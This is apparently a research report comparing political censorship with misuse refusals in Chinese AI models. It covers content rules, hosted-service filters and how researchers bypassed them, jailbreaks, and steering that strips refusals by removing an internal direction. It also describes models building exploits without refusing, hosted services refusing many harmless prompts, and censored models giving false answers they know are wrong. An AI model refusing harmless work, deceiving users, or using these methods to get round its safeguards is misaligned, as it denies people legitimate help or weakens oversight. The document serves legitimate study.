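| Permissive | 270 (90%) | 3 (1%) | Fails must-refuse |

The selective model would also have to pass the content test, in which no more than 100 of 1,000 replies may contain a listed risk.

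Together, the tests favour answers that follow the official line on some subjects. For example, if a model refuses to say how China chooses its leaders, the refusal counts towards the 5% limit. If it replies that the Communist Party allows no competitive national elections, an assessor might mark the answer as harming the national image. An answer that praises "whole-process people's democracy" would pass both tests.

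This is an inference from the scoring rules, because the standard lists subjects and leaves companies to write the actual questions. Some questions about China's system may be so mild that a plain factual answer also passes. Companies might put others, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, in the must-refuse bank. The incentive fits Ozerov's finding that most recent Chinese models rarely refused political questions and often endorsed Beijing's positions, but this match alone does not show that the rules caused the behaviour.

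### Weapons and malicious code

The rules are much vaguer about the most dangerous kinds of misuse. The table compares the subjects the binding rules name, the questions the standard guarantees, and the penalties that apply:

| Subject | In binding AI rules? | Minimum must-refuse questions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subversion, separatism | Yes | 20 for each risk | Up to suspension of the service |
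| Promoting terrorism or violence | Yes | 20 for each risk | Up to suspension of the service |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Not by name | 0 | None specific |
| Malicious code | Not by name | 0 | None specific |
| Self-harm | For companion chatbots | 0 | Suspension and fines |

Some of the 31 risks could cover weapons or malicious code indirectly. The core-values group includes promoting terrorism, promoting violence and "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". But instructions for growing a pathogen don't necessarily promote either, and the last item applies only if another law bans the content.

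A company could put weapons questions in its must-refuse bank, but the model might still pass without refusing any of them. Suppose 20 of the bank's 500 questions are about weapons. A sample of 300 would contain 12 of these on average. If the model answered all 12 and refused everything else, it would refuse 288 of the 300 questions, or 96%. It would fail only if the sample contained more than 15 weapons questions, which would happen about 5% of the time.

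The same is true of any single political risk, because the 95% threshold applies to the sample as a whole. But the standard at least ensures that companies include questions about separatism in the bank, while it doesn't ensure that they include any about weapons.

The 2024 document did mention these dangers. It told companies to focus on the risk of people using generative AI to "write malware or create biological or chemical weapons", and to be cautious about AI that could deceive humans or copy itself. But this passage was in chapter 4 and the required assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so compliance with it was not tested. The 2025 standard omits the passage.

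The main text of the 2025 standard is also poorly suited to dual-use requests. Asking for an exploit for a known browser flaw, without stating a purpose, is not obviously extreme, so the instruction to answer all other questions arguably applies. GLM-5.2 behaved in a similar way, refusing most openly malicious hacking requests but none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks. This may be a coincidence, because the must-answer bank does not have to include questions about hacking, so companies face little pressure to make their models answer them.

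Article 14 of the Interim Measures is more general. A company that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities must act, such as by warning the user, limiting the service or cutting off access, and must report the case. That would apply to a criminal using a chatbot to prepare a cyberattack. But the duty begins only once the company has discovered the activity, and no test measures how often the model refuses such requests beforehand.

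The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 discusses weapons more directly but is not binding. TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre published it in September 2025, under the CAC's guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework's new warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". According to the framework, extremists or terrorists could obtain this knowledge through an AI system that retrieves documents.

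One proposed remedy is to exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment suggests that this would not cover the case the framework describes, where the system retrieves the information. The framework sets no minimum refusal rate and carries no penalty.

The guidance could still influence later rules. Sheehan and Singer note that China tends to turn such guidance into technical standards quickly, and ten days after the release TC260 began recruiting organisations to draft a standard for grading AI risks. They also write that control over political content has been the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect content controls to remain prominent.

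### Self-harm and companion chatbots

Self-harm is the only misuse subject in this comparison for which a binding AI rule sets explicit duties. On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules, effective 15 July, for chatbots that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual friends and partners. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the rules article by article.

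Article 8 bans content that encourages, glorifies or implies self-harm or suicide. It also repeats the usual political bans, including those on subversion and separatism, and adds one on "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own.

When a user is in danger, the rules require more than a refusal. Under Article 13, if a user shows extreme emotions, the service must promptly produce calming messages and encourage them to seek help. If the user shows clear signs of self-harm or suicide, the company must intervene, for example by offering assistance, and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

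An earlier draft of the rules would have required a human to carry out a "manual takeover of the conversation" when a user clearly raised self-harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this requirement striking and logistically complicated. The full text of the final rules, available in Japanese translation as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), does not include it.

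Companies must assess a companion service before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how the service recognises and responds to users in crisis, but the rules set no pass mark comparable to the 95% refusal rate.

If no other law provides a penalty, the authorities can warn a company, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If the company refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. These fines are small for a large developer, so an order to stop the service is probably the stronger deterrent.

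The rules exclude customer service, question-answering, work assistants and educational tools that involve no continuing emotional interaction, even though someone might ask one of these about suicide. A general assistant used mainly for facts and coding would probably fall outside the rules, though a companion feature within the same app could be covered. For services outside the rules, the nearest provisions are the Interim Measures' ban on endangering people's physical or psychological well-being and the matching item in the standard's risk list. For that item, the standard requires 20 questions in the content bank and none in the must-refuse bank.

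### Voluntary testing by CAICT

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute, runs voluntary safety tests that cover more than political content. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT invited companies to register for a first round in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results.

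The programme has five categories. The tests ChinAI highlights include the safety of coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for developing large models. Others assess how well AI agents can automate security work and how independently AI can write code. None of these tests measures whether models refuse requests about biological or chemical weapons.

CAICT has found problems in earlier tests. In July 2025 it published safety ratings for the use of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in coding. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to induce such output. But CAICT anonymised most of its published results, so customers often cannot tell which model had the problem.

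ChinAI also cites an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing. According to ChinAI's summary, China's regulation of the most advanced AI depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reporting to the government. It does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

### Whom the rules bind

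The Interim Measures regulate services, not models. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The Measures also cover foreign services that reach that public. If those services break the rules, Article 20 requires the CAC to have other agencies take "technical measures" against them.

Article 17 of the Measures applies only to public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, although Pan and Xu write that the Measures require government approval of all Chinese models before release. On a plain reading, a company that posts open weights for users abroad is not providing a service to the mainland public. The Measures also do not govern an American company that downloads those weights and offers the model to American customers.

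The rules can still affect models abroad indirectly. If a developer releases the same weights that it uses for its Chinese service, the released model will retain any political training the developer used to pass the content test, but it won't include the service's filters. The rules don't forbid training a separate version for foreign users, but that would take extra work.

The 2024 document gave developers another reason to have their models comply. Any company that built a public service on someone else's foundation model had to choose one already filed with the authorities, so an unfiled model would have been of little use to Chinese businesses serving the public. The 2025 standard does not repeat this requirement, but it does cover services that run on a user's own phone or computer. Providers of these services must include a safety module that checks replies against keyword lists. This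 duty does not extend to a foreign user who downloads the weights independently.

None of these binding rules specifically requires developers to ensure that models whose weights they release abroad refuse to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Framework 2.0 warns that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". It proposes strengthening assessments of how security flaws spread from open models to the systems built on them, a countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

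## Whether the two kinds of refusal are separate inside the system

Political and misuse refusals seem to be partly separate. In one large Chinese model, researchers removed most political refusals without reducing the misuse refusals they tested, but the same method weakened both kinds in smaller models. On hosted services, filters can add refusals that the model itself would not have made.

If a single general caution produced both kinds, a developer could not easily change one without changing the other.

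### Political filters on hosted services

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues looked for filters in five chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They presented the study at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, but took the measurements in March 2025.

The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 questions on sensitive subjects. A program typed each question into the chatbots' ordinary websites in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times per language. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's server, which let them compare what the service sent with what the user saw.

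When asked who leads China, for example, Qwen named Xi Jinping, and the server sent the answer. A filter then hid it, so the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content.

All five services blocked some questions before the model began to reply, and stopped or removed some answers that the model had started writing. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some questions between these two stages, after searching the web.

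| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) |

The table counts only questions that filters blocked, so a low figure does not mean that a service discusses politics freely. Doubao's filters blocked the fewest questions, but Doubao refused more harmful political requests than any other Chinese model in Liu and colleagues' later test.

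When the question filter on DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the start, it did so all five times. Each of these questions contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter by itself, as in older Chinese censorship systems. One was "What does 'May 35th' mean?", which uses a euphemism for 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen killings.

The filters on answers were much less consistent. In 349 cases, a service blocked at least one of five answers, but it blocked all five in only 29 of those cases. This is unsurprising, because a model words its answer differently each time and may leave out the content that triggers the filter.

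Ablove and colleagues argue that companies still use filters because training alone is too unreliable to satisfy Chinese law. When a model refused a question without a filter, it did so in only about three of five attempts on average. A model that refused banned questions at that rate would fall far short of the 95% threshold in China's safety standard. Ablove and colleagues also asked Qwen five times why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had been dismissed. One answer denied the dismissal and called it a normal personnel change, while the other four discussed the dismissal and reports of an affair.

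Ablove and colleagues eventually got past the filters for every blocked question, so the filters would stop most ordinary users but not a determined one. The services also filtered answers for people outside mainland China, including users in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

The study's questions were about politically sensitive subjects, so it does not show whether the same filters also block misuse requests, as DeepSeek's filter for R1 was meant to do.

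### Kimi K3 with and without its hosted service

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) suggests that a filter can greatly increase refusals, including refusals of harmless requests. Agarwal compared Moonshot's hosted service with the downloadable weights, which ran on another company's servers without Moonshot's filter. The audit used XSTest, a public set of prompts that includes harmless questions worded to resemble dangerous ones.

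| Version of Kimi K3 | Refused harmless prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's hosted service | 70% | 98% |
| Weights without the filter | 4% | 86.5% |

Based on these figures, most of Kimi K3's misuse refusals come from its weights. The hosted service refused unsafe prompts at a rate about 11 percentage points higher than the weights alone, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts was also 66 points higher.

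Agarwal attributes the extra refusals to Moonshot's filter because most of the harmless prompts got an empty reply. That explanation is plausible, but the two versions also had different hosting companies, and Kimi's written reasoning was on in the hosted version and off in the other.

The audit is also one researcher's work, and its refusal figures for XSTest differ between the appendix and the main text. It reports no tests of Chinese political questions, so it cannot show whether Kimi's political restrictions come mainly from the filter or the weights.

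### Political restrictions in the weights

Some political restrictions remain when people run a model independently, so filters are not the only source. *R1dacted* collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as unsafe. When tested with 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics.

About 97% of R1's censored replies to the 10,030 prompts were stock answers favourable to China, and fewer than 3% were explicit refusals. Whatever produces R1's political restrictions must therefore do more than trigger refusals.

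Further training can remove these restrictions. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about censored topics, and the retrained model censored none of the 10,030 prompts in the ways the researchers had identified. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reasonably concludes that R1's censorship is neither a thin mask over a neutral model nor permanent.

*R1dacted* also casts doubt on some of the evidence for political censorship. It found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83% of Webster's prompts, close to the 85% Webster reported for R1. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful in a Chinese political setting, so refusing them as misuse would have been reasonable. R1's stock pro-China answers are still evidence of political restriction, but the 85% figure greatly overstates how much of R1's behaviour was specific to a Chinese model.

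### Removing political refusals while keeping misuse refusals

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) provide the strongest evidence that the two kinds of refusal can be separated. In *Refusal Steering*, they tried to reduce political refusals in three of Alibaba's Qwen models without retraining them.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can compare the activations for prompts the model refuses with those for prompts it answers. The average difference is called a direction, and shifting the activations along it can make refusals more or less common.

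To check whether misuse refusals survived, García-Ferrero and colleagues used JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests on subjects such as fraud and disinformation. The table shows refusal rates before and after the change:

| Qwen model | Political prompts | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| 4 billion, with written reasoning | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
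| 4 billion, without written reasoning | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

The political rates include official-line answers and deflections, because the AI judge counted those as refusals too.

In the largest model, political refusals fell by 68 points and misuse refusals did not fall. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that a larger model can represent different kinds of refusal separately, while a small one combines them. This fits the results, but three models are too few to establish that size is the reason.

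Separating the two kinds of refusal was difficult even in the largest model. The researchers tried eight versions of their method on it, and only one succeeded. The other seven reduced the model's JailbreakBench refusals to between 81% and 92%. The successful version lowered the model's score on engineering questions from 77% to 68%.

A single mechanism could in principle produce the successful result. Suppose a model gives every request a caution score and refuses any request that scores above 5. Political questions score 6 and requests for help with fraud score 10. Lowering every score by 2 would remove all the political refusals and none of the misuse refusals, even though the same score produced both.

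The less successful versions count against this explanation. One left political refusals at 67% but cut misuse refusals to 87%. If there were only one score, misuse refusals should not have started to disappear until the political ones were gone. The two kinds are therefore probably at least partly separate in this model. A stronger test would also try to remove misuse refusals while keeping political ones.

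### What the JailbreakBench result leaves open

The altered model may be less safe than the original despite its 99% score. With only 100 requests, the true refusal rate could plausibly be as low as 95%. The test also used requests that any model should refuse, so it is weak evidence about dual-use requests, such as the hacking tasks that several Chinese models never refused.

The altered model might also be easier to jailbreak. In the example with caution scores, a request for help with fraud still scores 8 after the change, so the model refuses it. But a jailbreak now has to lower the score by 3 points instead of 5. A test of direct requests would not detect this.

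Some misuse refusals may even have disappeared among the political prompts. These prompts appear to come from Webster's collection, which contains many harmful requests. García-Ferrero and colleagues considered a refusal rate of 30 to 40% reasonable for their selection, because some prompts could encourage insurrection. Their best result was 24%, below that range.

### Comparing the representations inside a model

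Another approach is to compare how a model represents political subjects and harmful requests. The influential early paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that removing one direction from a model's activations could stop it from refusing harmful requests.

Later work found that this direction does not account for every kind of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the direction from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models nearly eliminated refusals on two sets of harmful requests. But the models still refused about 30 to 50% of the prompts in some categories unrelated to safety. Those categories were not specifically political, so the result only shows that refusals can have more than one cause.

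In five models, Frank compared a political direction, which captures the difference between politically sensitive and ordinary prompts, with a safety direction, which captures the difference between harmful and harmless ones. Frank measured their similarity by cosine, which is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

The cosine was close to 0 in four of the models: Qwen, Yi from the Chinese company 01.AI, Microsoft's Phi, and a small DeepSeek model. In Zhipu's GLM, it reached 0.93 in the early layers, the first stages of the model's processing. When Frank used a broader set of political prompts, it fell to 0.16, so GLM's apparent overlap may depend on the choice of prompts.

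These measurements suggest that most of the models recognise the two subjects separately, but both subjects could still trigger the same refusal mechanism.

Frank reports some evidence from Qwen3-8B that the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism, but treats this as a hypothesis. Frank says that removing the model's safety direction also removed political censorship. But in the detailed results, 35% of the model's replies to political prompts were still refusals after this change and another 23% were evasive, perhaps because the figures include weaker versions of the change.

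*How Alignment Routes*, a follow-up by Frank (2026), traced refusals to particular components. In three small models, one component helped trigger a refusal and several later ones strengthened it. The political tests used Qwen3-8B, and the harmful-request tests used mainly Phi and Google's Gemma. The similar pattern could mean that models learn all refusals in much the same way, but it does not show that any one model uses the same components for both kinds.

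The political half of that comparison is also narrow, because Qwen3-8B refused all eight questions about Tiananmen but only one of the other 112 political questions. The study therefore provides little evidence about how models produce official-line answers, which are more common in many recent Chinese models.

### What models know but do not say

Chinese models have often learned the political facts they leave out of their answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested this with 90 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, the Falun Gong religious movement and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an American model's answers and checked with a second model.

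Alibaba's Qwen3 models often gave false answers about censored subjects but occasionally gave correct ones. Several methods made correct answers more common. The most revealing was training the models on examples of honesty unrelated to those subjects. This training did not teach them the facts, so the models must already have learned them.

The models could also recognise many of their own false statements. When Casademunt and colleagues asked the models to judge their own answers, the models did nearly as well as an uncensored model.

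The models may not know everything they leave out. The researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered correctly. No method eliminated every false answer, and some of the remaining errors may reflect real gaps in knowledge.

The two most effective methods that needed no retraining also worked on larger models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax. According to the researchers' online summary of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, GLM, Kimi and Xiaomi's MiMo were already fairly truthful on these questions, although Kimi showed some signs of censorship.

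Other studies support the same conclusion. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 accurately answered all 32 of Frank's political questions in English but refused questions on some of the same subjects in Chinese. On the hosted services that Ablove and colleagues tested, filters sometimes hid answers that the models had almost finished writing.

Misuse refusals, like political ones, can hide knowledge without removing it. DeepSeek V4 Pro kept nearly all of its tested abilities when FAR.AI jailbroke it. Hidden knowledge therefore does not show whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism.

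### Models trained on Chinese models' output

Companies often build new models from Chinese ones, and some researchers worry that political restrictions will spread this way. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this "censorship leakage". But a company may avoid the restrictions in the original weights by using distillation, which means training a different model on the Chinese model's answers.

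The American company CTGT tested distillation by training a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reports that the new model did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek claimed there was no evidence that they existed. The new model said that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

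CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. The study covered only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. CTGT sells distilled models, so it has an interest in showing that distillation is safe, although it says its own do not use Chinese models.

One possible explanation is that the training examples contained few censored answers. *R1dacted* supports this. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 censored no more than 0.3% of the prompts that R1 had censored. But when the researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, the resulting model censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. It also became more restrictive on other sensitive subjects, while its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed.

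The distilled models may retain some restrictions that this test missed. Yadav and colleagues tested one of the six and found that it refused far more harmless political questions than the original Llama model did.

Albergotti warns that if censorship is easy to remove, other safeguards may be too. CTGT's study did not test general safety prompts, so it does not show whether the new model kept DeepSeek's misuse refusals or lost them along with the censorship.

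## What the difference shows about developers' training objectives

Chinese developers deliberately restrict what their models say about politics, and several have released models that carry out hacking tasks without refusing. But the same developers also train their models to refuse openly malicious requests. This evidence partly supports the conclusion, often drawn by critics, that the developers care more about political compliance than about preventing misuse, but refusal rates alone cannot show which goal mattered more to them.

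The inference has three premises:

1. What a model refuses reflects what its developer trained or filtered for.
2. The model's political restrictions are broader or more consistent than its misuse restrictions.
3. No other cause explains the difference.

If all three are true, the developer probably put political compliance ahead of preventing misuse. If any is false, the refusals don't show this, though it might still be true.

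### Refusals as evidence of a developer's choices

A model can pick up a political restriction that its developer did not choose. Text from Chinese state media influences American models as well as Chinese ones. A model from the French company Mistral denied in Chinese that there were camps in Xinjiang.

Models can also learn from text that other models wrote. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, September 2025) acknowledges that some web pages in the training text contained many answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add such answers intentionally. If those pages included refusals, R1 may have learned some of its caution about misuse from an American company's models.

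However, training on a cautious model's answers does not reliably pass on its caution. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a small Qwen3 model fine-tuned on answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average attack success rate of 42.2% across nine safety tests, compared with 30.3% for the same base model trained with a different recipe. For a larger Qwen3 model, the rates were 33.5% and 12.1%. The recipes may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that weak misuse refusals can be a side effect of copying another model's skills.

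Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude through distillation, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. It says that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards.

The same article contains the most direct allegation that a Chinese developer trained for political compliance. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, Party leaders and authoritarianism, "likely" to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and outsiders cannot check the claim because Anthropic did not publish the political prompts.

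Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were few for language-model training, and political questions were only one of the three uses Anthropic listed. But training a model to censor political topics may not take many examples. In the *R1dacted* experiments, 30 censored answers about Taiwan were enough to make a model censor nearly all new questions about it.

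Political restrictions are better evidence of a developer's choices than missing misuse refusals are. Someone had to write the keyword lists behind the political filters, and R1's stock political answers are too uniform to be an accident of web text. When a model doesn't refuse a misuse request, the developer may have decided to allow the request, never considered it, or tried to train a refusal and failed.

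### The hypothesis about Kimi K3 and Claude

Training on an American model's answers might also explain why a Chinese model is weak in a particular area. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did much better on general tests.

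The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned mostly from Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of how to build an exploit. If so, K3 would match Claude in many subjects but not in hacking.

The hypothesis could also help explain why K3 did not refuse hacking tasks. If Moonshot discarded the blocked requests, K3 would have learned neither to build the exploits nor to refuse.

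Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic had earlier attributed to Moonshot 3.4 million exchanges aimed at subjects such as coding, data analysis and tool use, but not hacking.

Distillation remains a hypothesis. The Decoder calls it "one explanation", and the British and American evaluators did not mention it in their assessment. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) offers a competing explanation, attributing the gap between open-weight and leading closed models more to difficulty sustaining long operations and recovering from setbacks than to a lack of cybersecurity knowledge.

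*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) says that Moonshot's next model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, which included much more reinforcement learning. On Moonshot's own exploit test, K3 solved 33.3% of tasks, and a version of K3.1 Pro trained without any limits on hacking material solved 90.5%. This result does not settle the matter, because the extra training may have taught the model to persist with long tasks, or the hacking material may have filled a gap in its knowledge.

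A better test would compare K3 with Claude on long tasks of similar difficulty, some involving hacking and some not. K3 should fall behind mainly on the hacking tasks that Anthropic's filters block if The Decoder is right, and on long tasks of every kind if Irregular is right.

K3's low score is weak evidence of what Moonshot wanted, because a model can be bad at hacking even if its developer never tried to prevent misuse.

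### Where political restrictions are stronger

Whether political restrictions are stronger than misuse restrictions depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Stronger on politics? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, asked directly | No | It refused about two thirds of political questions and all openly malicious requests |
| Four Chinese models tested by Liu and co-authors | No | They refused 86% of requests for help with lawful politics in China and all misuse requests |
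| Chinese models relative to American ones | Yes | The gap in refusals is larger for politics |
| GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on hacking tasks | Probably | They refused none, but political restrictions also tend to weaken in agents |
| Any of these models under jailbreaks | Unclear | Both kinds of refusal often fail |
| Self-harm requests | Unknown | The main tests did not cover them |

The premise is false for plain requests, even if answers that repeat the official line count as restrictions. Aleph Alpha's scoring system rated 17 to 41% of the Chinese models' political answers as balanced, so at most 83% were restricted. The premise is probably true for dual-use hacking tasks, so any explanation of developers' priorities has to account mainly for those tasks.

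### Other explanations

Chinese rules specify political restrictions in far more detail than restrictions on weapons or hacking, and the authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. This would give a company a reason to work harder on political compliance whatever its managers believed. Such pressure explains why political compliance might come first, and doesn't count against the claim that it does.

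The law cannot explain all the differences between Chinese models, because developers under the same rules got very different results. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gave unsafe replies to 29.7% of jailbroken questions, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 26.2%, while R1 without its filter gave unsafe replies to 85.9%. The figures for Qwen and Claude include any filters that were running, so the comparison is not entirely fair to R1.

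Changes in the law would provide a better test of whether legal pressure drives developers' choices. China's rules for companion chatbots introduced explicit duties on self-harm in July 2026. If legal pressure matters, companion services should have improved more at handling self-harm since then than general assistants from the same companies.

Refusals of hacking requests may provide a similar test. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting, says that in October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware and on tools that find software flaws automatically. If developers started training models to refuse such tasks only after rules like these took effect, the rules would be the likely reason.

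A model could refuse political questions more reliably than hacking requests even if its developer put equal effort into both, because dual-use requests are harder to recognise. A question about Tiananmen names its subject, while a request for an exploit may look the same whether it comes from a criminal or a security team. If a developer wrote 5,000 training examples on Chinese politics and 5,000 on hacking, the model would easily learn to recognise the political ones because they keep mentioning the same names and events. It would learn less from the hacking examples because the user's purpose is often unclear.

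Safety-trained models also refuse legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) describes models refusing to help people who defend computer systems, and reports a "counterintuitive" refusal rate for requests that explicitly said the work was authorised.

Researchers could test this explanation by asking a model to label each task as potentially harmful or not before asking it to carry the task out. Liu and co-authors used a similar check for political organising. If a model labels an attack correctly and then performs it anyway, a failure to recognise harm does not explain its compliance. Still, a developer that cannot distinguish attackers from defenders can choose to have its model refuse both, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in SaferAI's hacking tests. Chinese developers have been unwilling to make that trade-off, which is at least partly a choice.

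**Side effects of reasoning training.** *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model built on the same base, and asked whether training R1 to reason had weakened its safeguards. DeepSeek's own figures show the same decline, but the China Media Project's tests suggest that political restrictions became tighter:

| Measure | V3 | R1 |
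|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to direct questions, no filter | 17.6% | 25.2% |
| Unsafe replies under jailbreaks, no filter | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| Politically sensitive questions answered completely | 52% | 30% |

If reasoning training weakened every restriction, R1 should have answered more political questions, but it answered fewer. This is the best evidence that DeepSeek maintained its political restrictions more carefully than its misuse safeguards. However, the China Media Project asked only about 50 questions, and filters might have affected some of its results. DeepSeek had not ignored misuse either, since its filter stopped most unsafe replies on its official service.

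Part of R1's decline came from its written reasoning. On HarmBench, where a higher score is safer, V3 scored 67 without the filter. R1 scored 58 when DeepSeek judged only its final answers and 35 when it also judged the reasoning. R1 evidently often put harmful material in its reasoning that it left out of its answer. This pattern looks more like a side effect than a decision to allow misuse.

A developer with fewer safety staff might have time to teach a model to refuse plain requests but not to defend it against many kinds of jailbreak. Political refusals should then be fragile too, and they often are. Liu and co-authors' automated attack overcame about three quarters of the Chinese models' refusals of harmful political requests.

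Staff numbers and budgets would help to test this explanation, especially if the figures separated political reviewers from misuse testers. A company with many political reviewers and few misuse testers would fit the critics' account, but a company short of both would not.

Customers dislike unnecessary refusals, and some have turned to Chinese models after American ones declined to help with security work. DeepSeek rates refusals slightly below safe answers but far above unsafe ones. In its safety tests across 50 languages, a safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none.

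Developers also have reason to train agents that complete their tasks. The abstract of Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) highlights a large system for generating agent-training tasks and a stage of reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. If such training rewards a model only for completing tasks, the model may become less likely to stop and refuse.

A purely commercial developer would presumably loosen political restrictions for foreign customers as well. Kimi K2 Thinking fits this prediction, since it agreed with far fewer Party talking points in English than in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers still strongly favoured Beijing. Kimi K3's hosted service also refused 70% of the harmless prompts in Agarwal's audit, which is unlikely to have pleased customers. Developers' internal experiments on how refusals affect sales would be more informative than any of these results.

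Some developers may deliberately leave room for security research. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations check their own software, according to InternetUA. A developer that believed this might train its model to refuse openly malicious requests but let it build exploits when the user states no bad purpose. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both behaved this way.

Openness to security research would be a more convincing explanation if a developer had published a policy before release stating which hacking tasks its model should perform and, as *Defensive Refusal Bias* recommends, had measured how often the model refuses legitimate security work. It would not explain why GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more readily than American models.

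These explanations can all be true at once. A small company might assign its limited staff to political compliance because the law requires it, and leave hacking tasks unrestricted because customers want them. The premise that no other cause explains the difference is therefore the weakest of the three.

### Developers' own accounts

DeepSeek's published account of R1 describes its work on misuse in much more detail than its work on politics. According to the supplement, the reinforcement learning data included 12,000 questions about harmlessness, roughly 7 to 8% of all the questions listed. This complicates the statement in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, written several months earlier, that R1 had not had "extensive safety training". DeepSeek did train R1 to be safe, but most of the data was for other purposes.

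*DeepSeek-R1* says the safety labels used in R1's training followed "predefined safety guidelines", which may or may not have covered Chinese politics. The filter on DeepSeek's official service gives a better idea of the company's standards. Its eleven rules explicitly prohibit several kinds of misuse, including help with controlled biochemicals and online fraud.

The political rules are vaguer. Replies must comply with local laws and must not deny existing regulations, teach people to bypass network restrictions or explain the significance of "cults", a term Chinese authorities apply to Falun Gong. None of the rules mentions the Communist Party, Taiwan or Tiananmen.

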